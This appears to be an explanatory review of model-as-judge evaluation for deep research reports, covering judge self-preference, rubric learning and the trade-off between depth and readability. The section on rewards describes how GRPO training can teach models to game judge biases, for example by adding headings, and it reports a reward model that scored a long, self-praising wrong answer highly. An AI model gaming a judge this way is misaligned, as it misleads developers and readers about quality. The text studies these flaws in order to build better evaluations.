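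*Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) used human scores to estimate any extra credit that model judges gave to their own answers and to those from their model family. Nine models answered 596 questions and summarisation tasks, then scored all 5,364 answers on six dimensions, including helpfulness and completeness. Three trained people also rated every answer. The estimates came from a regression that predicted each judge's scores from the human ones and allowed for how lenient the judge was.

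GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both favoured their own answers, and GPT and Claude judges also favoured answers from other models in their own families. The Llama and Mistral judges showed no family bias, and Llama 3 8B was harder on its own answers than on others. The results stayed much the same when the researchers controlled for length or replaced the human scores with those of models from other families.

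The effects were small, around 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. But most answers scored between 0.90 and 1, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differed by about 0.02, so a bias of that size could decide which of them ranked higher.

Self-preference may be partly a matter of style. If a judge likes bold text more than people do, and models from its family use a lot of it, the regression will attribute the extra points to family bias. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that this could distort their estimates. The human scores were also not very reliable, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.28, although all three raters gave the same score 81% of the time. For a benchmark, the cause hardly matters, because the related models benefit either way. The safest precaution is to use judges from several families and report their scores separately.

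### When the score becomes a reward

Benchmarks use rubric scores to compare finished systems, but developers also use these scores to train new ones. In reinforcement learning, a system writes several answers to a question, a judge scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. A bias in the judge that barely affects a ranking can have a much larger effect in training, because the system has thousands of opportunities to learn which features raise its scores.

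The arithmetic of a common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), shows how this happens. It turns each score into an "advantage", which determines how strongly training encourages that answer:

advantage = (answer's score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

If a system trained with GRPO writes four bus reports with equally good content, three might score 0.70 while the fourth scores 0.72 because it has more headings. GRPO subtracts the average score, 0.705, and divides by the standard deviation, about 0.0087, so the fourth report's advantage is 0.015/0.0087, or 1.73. Its advantage would also be 1.73 if the headings had raised its score to 0.90, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the size of the bonus. So when reports are equally good, the model learns only to add headings, even if the judge's preference for them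 is tiny. GRPO also penalizes moving too far from the original model, which slows this process but doesn't correct its direction.

*Self-Improvement of Open-Ended and Long-Form Responses via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, by Liang, Li and colleagues, gives an example of a general reward model scoring a worse answer above a better one. The task was to write an appeal to save the television series *The Exorcist* in 66 words. One answer had 688 words, misunderstood the request and included a passage labelled "Depth and Insight" that described the answer's merits. Another had 58 words and did what was asked. People gave the long answer 1 out of 5 and the short one 4, but the reward model scored them 0.37 and 0.22, so training on that reward would have encouraged the worse answer.

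Liang and colleagues trained a small reward model, PrefBERT, on existing quality ratings, and it scored the same answers 0.45 and 0.82. They then trained small language models with different rewards. GPT-4, acting as a judge, rated answers from models trained with ROUGE-L or BERTScore lower than the untrained model's answers. Training with PrefBERT produced better answers, which human experts also preferred to those from models trained with the older metrics. This is encouraging evidence that a reward based on quality ratings can improve long answers. But PrefBERT gives one overall score without a rubric, and the answers were far shorter than research reports.

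### Learning the rubric from people's choices

A rubric used for training should reward what readers value, but experts can't write one for each of thousands of training questions. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* describes how to train a model to write them. At least three annotators compared two reports on each question, and their majority votes gave 5,651 preferences. The model received a reward when a judge using its rubric scored the preferred report higher, and a smaller reward when another model rated the rubric's design favourably.

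The researchers used the finished rubric writer to train a research system, Tongyi-DeepResearch. The table compares the rubric writer with other sources of rubrics. The first column of figures shows how often each rubric favoured the report that people preferred, and the second shows the trained system's RACE score on *DeepResearch Bench*.

| Source of the rubrics | Agreement with people | RACE score after training |
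|---|---|---|
| No rubric training | – | 41.8 |
| One general rubric written by people | 48.8% | 42.9 |
| GPT-5 | 60.8% | 43.4 |
| A model trained to imitate GPT-5's rubrics | 59.6% | 43.4 |
| A model trained on people's choices | 65.7% | 49.3 |

The general rubric did no better than chance at predicting people's choices. The test was hard because the researchers had kept only the two best reports for each question. Rubrics learned from people's choices did best, and training on them raised the system's score from about 72% to about 97% of the reference reports' underlying score.

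The researchers treat 71.4%, the rate at which two annotators agreed, as a practical ceiling on the rubrics' accuracy. The real ceiling is probably higher, because the rubrics had to match the majority of three people, which is more predictable than one person's choice. All three annotators agreed on 57.8% of the pairs and two of three on the rest, so the average annotator was in the majority about 86% of the time. This figure is somewhat inflated because each person's own vote counted towards the majority. The rubrics may therefore miss much of what people value.

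It is also unclear how much of the improvement in RACE scores human readers would notice. The scores for comprehensiveness and depth rose by more than nine points each and readability by about six, which suggests that the reports gained more than polish. But model judges gave all of these scores, and better writing could have led them to rate the other dimensions higher too, a halo effect. RACE also gave some reports with planted reasoning flaws higher scores than sound ones.

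Before the annotators saw the reports, the researchers removed those with obvious factual errors, muddled citations or shallow reasoning. This made the comparisons more informative about subtle differences, but it also removed many of the polished but false reports, so the rubric writer may have had little chance to learn to penalise confident mistakes.

The study's main results don't include the most direct test, which would be to have people compare reports from before and after training. That comparison would show whether readers prefer the new reports as often as the RACE scores imply. If they had no preference, the system would have learned to raise the judge's scores without improving what readers value. The readers would need enough time and knowledge to check the claims, because otherwise polish could mislead them too.

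## Must a deeper answer be harder to read?

Deeper analysis usually makes an answer more useful, but it also gives the reader more conditions to keep in mind and more terms to learn. For example, "Electric buses pay for themselves" is easy to read. A more careful answer would add that this takes ten years on busy routes and almost seventeen on quiet ones, assuming a stable electricity price, and that a replacement battery could change the result. Xu and colleagues saw a similar conflict between completeness and conciseness.

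But the difficulty often comes from the writing. The same conditions are easy to follow in a small table with one sentence on what the city should do. Confused prose can also come from confused analysis. A writer who hasn't worked out which assumptions matter most tends to give them all equal space, leaving the reader to sort them. If this is right, depth and readability should often rise together, because both depend on understanding the subject.

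### Reasoning and readability across nine systems

CompareDR, the benchmark that combines separate scores with side-by-side comparisons, allows a rough test. The table shows the scores Wu and colleagues gave nine deep research systems over 40 questions, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| System | Reasoning | Readability |
|---|---|---|
| LongCat | 82.64 | 66.61 |
| ChatGPT | 74.83 | 72.35 |
| Kimi | 70.19 | 74.52 |
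| Claude | 52.03 | 45.33 |
| MiniMax | 47.33 | 57.63 |
| GPT Researcher | 36.35 | 46.30 |
| Gemini | 35.51 | 33.42 |
| DuMate | 35.08 | 44.05 |
| Qwen | 16.05 | 12.44 |

Overall, the systems with better reasoning scores also have better readability scores, which would not happen if deeper reports were always harder to read. The correlation between the two columns is about 0.92, and leaving out Qwen, which comes last on both, only lowers it to 0.88.

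Among the top three systems, however, the better a system reasons, the less readable it is. LongCat ranks first of the three in reasoning and last in readability, and Kimi the reverse. Once a system is good at both, improving one may start to come at the expense of the other. This is weak evidence, though, because three systems would fall into exactly reversed order one time in six by chance.

The high correlation also calls for caution. It comes from only nine systems, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.64 to 0.98. One judge, GPT-5.5, scored both qualities, so a halo effect may have inflated the correlation. The judge scored them separately, but Li and Chaturvedi found that scoring qualities separately often fails to remove the effect.

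A correlation across systems is also better evidence about their general ability than about whether depth makes an answer harder to read. An experienced consultant may write reports that are both deeper and clearer than a trainee's, but the consultant's most detailed report could still be harder to read than a simpler one they wrote.

Wu and colleagues used a second set of reports, covering seven of the nine systems, for most of their other experiments. In this set, including LongCat lowers the correlation between insight and readability from 0.96 to 0.64, because LongCat again had the highest score for insight (76.41) but the second lowest for readability (32.99).

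LongCat's readability was therefore 34 points higher in the nine-system set, and its insight was slightly higher too. The scores depend partly on which other systems are included, but that is unlikely to explain LongCat's gain, because the readability of ChatGPT, Kimi and Claude was five to eight points lower in that set. LongCat's reports seem to have become much easier to read without losing depth.

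### Why LongCat's reports were hard to read

LongCat shows the same pattern on other benchmarks. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Meituan, compares LongCat with the deep research systems of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

| Benchmark and quality | LongCat | Best of the other three |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepResearch Bench*: insight | 56.48 | 55.82 |
| *DeepResearch Bench*: readability | 49.96 | 51.51 |
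| *DeepResearch Bench II*: analysis | 60.69 | 52.26 |
| *DeepResearch Bench II*: presentation | 83.13 | 86.98 |
| *ResearchRubrics*: synthesis | 78.92 | 70.29 |
| *ResearchRubrics*: communication | 60.00 | 64.24 |

GPT-5.5 judged the first two benchmarks and Gemini 2.5 Pro the third, so the pattern doesn't come from a single judge's taste.

The way LongCat writes reports may make them harder to read for reasons that have little to do with depth. Several copies of the model research and write different sections at the same time, without access to one another's text. A program then joins the sections, and editing models remove the overlaps. In a report on investment theory, two sections described the same 1992 study in detail. The editing model kept the full account in one section and shortened the other to a brief mention that pointed to "S1.5". This was an internal label that didn't appear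 in the section's heading, so readers couldn't have used it to find the section. Fixing the label would make the report easier to read without making it less deep.

More editing seems to improve readability. In a test described in the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report*, an editor with access to source excerpts revised the same drafts up to three times. A judge then compared each version's readability with the unedited draft's, on a scale where 50 means no preference.

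| Version | *DeepResearch Bench II* | *ResearchRubrics* | Readability preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited draft | 55.87 | 85.91 | – |
| One round of editing | 55.15 | 85.18 | 50.42 |
| Two rounds | 55.68 | 86.87 | 53.33 |
| Three rounds | 58.38 | 86.00 | 53.96 |

After three rounds, the reports were slightly more readable and scored no lower on either benchmark. The small gains come from a limited set of development questions, and no people read the reports. The editor also had instructions to check facts, which could have raised the content scores independently of the writing.

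### What happens when one system does more research?

A more direct test is to have one system do more research on the same questions. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this in *FS-Researcher* with a system that collects notes and sources in a folder, then writes a report from them. They gave it 3, 5 or 10 rounds of research on ten questions from *DeepResearch Bench*. They also had a model rewrite the ten-round reports to add examples, reduce jargon and define technical terms, while keeping the ideas and arguments.

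| Rounds of research | Characters in the report | Insight | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21,300 | 52.27 | 51.43 |
| 5 | 25,100 | 53.43 | 51.93 |
| 10 | 29,200 | 54.70 | 51.66 |
| 10, then rewritten | – | 54.88 | 51.92 |

Insight rose with every increase in research. Readability rose and then fell, and the rewriting recovered almost exactly what had been lost. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the conflict between insight and readability is a matter of presentation. The results fit that view, but the loss and the recovery were each only about a quarter of a point on ten questions, which could easily be noise. The researchers also based the rewriting instructions on what they had seen on this benchmark, so the instructions may not help elsewhere.

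The loss was larger on one question, which asked for a comparison of the world's ten strongest insurance companies. Readability fell from 59.32 after three rounds to 54.79 after ten, which means the judge's underlying score fell by about 17% relative to the reference report's. In an excerpt from the ten-round report, one sentence lists the capital ratios of eight insurers on six different regulatory measures without explaining any of the measures, which may be why readability fell. The sentence is hard to read, and it is also shallow because a reader can't compare ratios that measure different things. A table with a note on each measure would have improved both readability and analysis.

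In another test, the system collected notes in the same way but wrote its report all at once instead of section by section. Insight fell by 8.8 points and readability by 4.8. A better writing process can therefore improve both at once, which supports the view that they need not conflict.

The strongest evidence that deeper answers are harder to read comes from a second benchmark, DeepConsult, which covers business questions. A judge compared reports from the system, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reports from OpenAI's deep research system on 20 questions. The Claude version won every comparison on comprehensiveness and completeness. On writing quality, it won 20%, lost 38% and tied the rest. Zhu and colleagues attribute the losses to the many technical terms and citations in its reports. Yet on *DeepResearch Bench*, the same version had the highest readability score of all the systems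 they listed. The two benchmarks use different questions, opponents and instructions for the judge, so whether a rich report counts as readable depends partly on how readability is tested.

*KAHAN* (2025), which describes a method for turning financial data into prose, also points to a mild conflict between insight and readability. The method analyses single items, then compares them in pairs, then adds broader levels of analysis. Readability peaked with the pairwise comparisons and fell slightly as the system added further levels. The paper suggests that these further levels favour insight but make the text somewhat less accessible.

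In all of these experiments, model judges scored the readability. None of them shows whether a person found the deeper reports harder to follow.

### What did human assessors prefer?

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has research teams test their systems on shared tasks. One task in 2026 was to write cited reports of up to 1,024 words from a large collection of web documents. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (Zendel, Ran and colleagues, 2026) describes the results for two of the team's systems, owa-glm5, which used the open-weight model GLM-5, and sol-research-first, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Human assessors compared the two systems' reports side by side with others, and a model checked how many rubric items each report covered.

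| First batch (17 topics) | owa-glm5 | sol-research-first |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric items fully covered | 82.1% | 88.7% |
| Bradley–Terry rating from human comparisons | 1,213 | 1,063 |
| Average length in words | 805 | 951 |
| Words per sentence | 21.8 | 34.9 |
| Flesch-Kincaid grade | 15.7 | 22.2 |

The assessors favoured owa-glm5 on 13 of the 17 topics, although it covered fewer rubric items overall (p = 0.006). On a topic about school safety, it covered a third of the items and won 13 of its 14 comparisons, while the other system covered five-sixths and won 6 of 14.

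By the Flesch-Kincaid formula, owa-glm5 was easier to read on all 17 topics, but the results don't establish that the assessors preferred it for that reason. If readability had driven their choices, owa-glm5 should have done best on the topics where its readability advantage was largest. The correlation between the size of the preference and the readability advantage was only 0.27 (p = 0.30). Length didn't explain the size of the preference either (correlation −0.15).

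These tests can't rule out an effect of readability. With 17 topics, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be statistically significant, so the tests could have missed a moderate link. The formula is also crude, since the difference in sentence length accounts for about five of the 6.5 grades between the systems. Zendel and colleagues point out that because owa-glm5 was easier to read on every topic, its readability can't be separated from anything else that set it apart, such as its tone, structure or handling of uncertainty.

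The preference reversed in the second batch of 25 topics, where sol-research-first had the higher rating (1,125 to 1,049), although the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). The assessors of this batch first read source documents and listed the facts that a good report should contain, which may have made them value coverage more. But the topics also changed, and on one of them owa-glm5 lost all eight comparisons because an editing step had replaced its 922-word draft with a single sentence.

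The result is more about richness than insightfulness, because the rubric items measured coverage. It shows that assessors can prefer a report that covers less, and that their preference may change with the method of judging.

### Readable for whom?

A rubric can't score readability well without some idea of the reader. "The depot needs a 4 MW connection" is a clear sentence to a transport engineer, but a councillor may need to know what a megawatt is and why the number matters. The medical program in *ExecRubrics*, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote, sets different thresholds for laypeople and professionals. If the question seems to come from a layperson, an answer gets the full 4 points for readability at a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 8 or below. If it seems to come from a professional, it gets full points at grade 10 or above. (A related formula, Flesch reading ease, can also earn the points.)

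The idea is sensible, but the code in *ExecRubrics* shows how hard it is to infer who the reader is from keywords. The program checks for laypeople first, and one of its clues is the phrase "what is". If someone writes, "As a nurse, what is the maximum daily dose of paracetamol?", the readability check treats the nurse as a layperson and rewards simple language. But a separate check on context detects the word "nurse" and rewards technical terms or a grade of 12 or above.

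The professional threshold also rewards difficult prose, as if experts benefited from it. When a doctor asks the question, a clear answer in short sentences can get 2.5 points while a tangled one gets 4. For patients or parents, the context check gives full marks to any answer containing "for example", however difficult the rest is. The program as a whole picked the physician's answer over a deliberately bad one in only 42% of 255 cases. The reader-specific thresholds are only one part of the program, so this figure doesn't show that they failed, but it gives little reason to trust them.

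Research on learning is a better guide to what different readers need, because it measures what people understand. Its main finding on this point is the expertise reversal effect, in which help that benefits beginners is useless or even harmful to people who already know the subject. *Greater Cognitive Effort for Better Learning* cites a series of studies, including a 1998 study by Kalyuga, Chandler and Sweller, that tested this with written explanations. Readers who knew little about the topic understood a text more deeply when it explained more, while knowledgeable readers understood more from the version that explained less. In a related study, adding a long verbal explanation to an equation didn't help advanced students, who could already understand the equation without it.

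The usual explanation involves working memory, which can hold only a few new things at once. Kalyuga, in *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications*, writes that strong support reduces the load on beginners but can have negative consequences for more knowledgeable learners. According to *Rethinking pre-training*, experts' organised knowledge lets them process new information efficiently. If a text explains what they already know, they still have to read the explanation and match it to that knowledge, which takes effort without teaching them anything.

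The effect also appears outside prose. *Twelve Tips for Recognizing and Addressing the Adverse Effects of Medical Education* describes a study in which beginners learned more from animations with explanatory text, while experts did better without the text. In *The Effects of Temporal Contiguity and Expertise on Acquisition of Tactical Movements*, novices remembered game tactics better when shown them in small steps, and the differences between formats depended on expertise. The idea rests on more than a few experiments. Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All* reports that a meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod found 60 relevant studies with 176 effect sizes.

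Most of this research concerns teaching materials, but a councillor reads a report to make a decision, not to pass a test. The texts that helped beginners explained more, but that doesn't mean beginners need shallower analysis. A bus report, for example, can keep the whole break-even calculation and add a sentence on what "break-even" means.

However, that extra sentence takes time to read, so depth and readability can still conflict. Suppose the councillor has ten minutes and reads 240 words a minute, which allows 2,400 words. The analysis takes 1,800 words when written for an engineer, and explaining eight technical ideas adds 100 words each, for a total of 2,600. The writer has to cut some of the analysis or some of the explanation, though a councillor with more time could read both. For the engineer, the 800 words of explanation are just unnecessary reading.

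### Four remedies

The easiest remedy is to state the audience in the rubric. Choubey and colleagues define a readable report partly as one that suits its intended audience, in their case Salesforce's sales staff, but none of the five components they score is about the audience. A judge that rates "lexical and syntactic complexity" still has to decide how much complexity a salesperson can handle. It would be better for the criterion itself to name the reader, for example "a councillor with no technical training can follow the cost comparison without looking anything up".

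Naming the reader is useful only if it affects the judge's scores. Researchers could test this by taking a bus report full of unexplained terms and having the judge score its readability twice, once for a councillor and once for an engineer. If both scores are the same, the named reader isn't affecting the score.

A layered answer suits readers with different needs. It might open with the recommendation and the main reason for it, then explain the analysis, and put detailed calculations and definitions in an appendix. The councillor can stop after the analysis, and the engineer can skip the definitions. This fits the expertise reversal effect, because nobody has to read explanations they don't need.

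The summary in a layered report can leave out an important condition, such as that the buses eventually pay for themselves only on busy routes. It also has to repeat the report's main points, and a judge that looks for repetition may mark the report down. A rubric for layered reports should therefore allow the summary to repeat the body and check that the two agree.

Separate scores let readers see what they are choosing between, though they don't make any report easier to read. In CompareDR's nine-system ranking, ChatGPT leads LongCat 83.08 to 82.62, with insight and readability each worth 20% of the total. Moving five percentage points of weight from readability to insight would put LongCat ahead, 83.33 to 83.17, so the order at the top depends on a small difference in priorities. Going by the separate scores, an engineer should look at LongCat and a hurried councillor at Kimi or ChatGPT.

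A minimum readability score for every report addresses a different problem, that of a report so hard to read that its analysis is wasted. In the seven-system set, LongCat came third overall despite a readability score of 32.99, because its strengths elsewhere made up for it. A minimum score would have exposed this weakness.

CompareDR's readability scores come almost entirely from comparisons, so a threshold of 50 would fail some systems however good they all were. It makes more sense to base a minimum readability standard on a few requirements that a judge can check in a single report, such as "states the recommendation in the first paragraph" and "explains each technical term where it first appears". An engineer wouldn't want every term explained, though, so a rubric should specify its audience before it sets a minimum.
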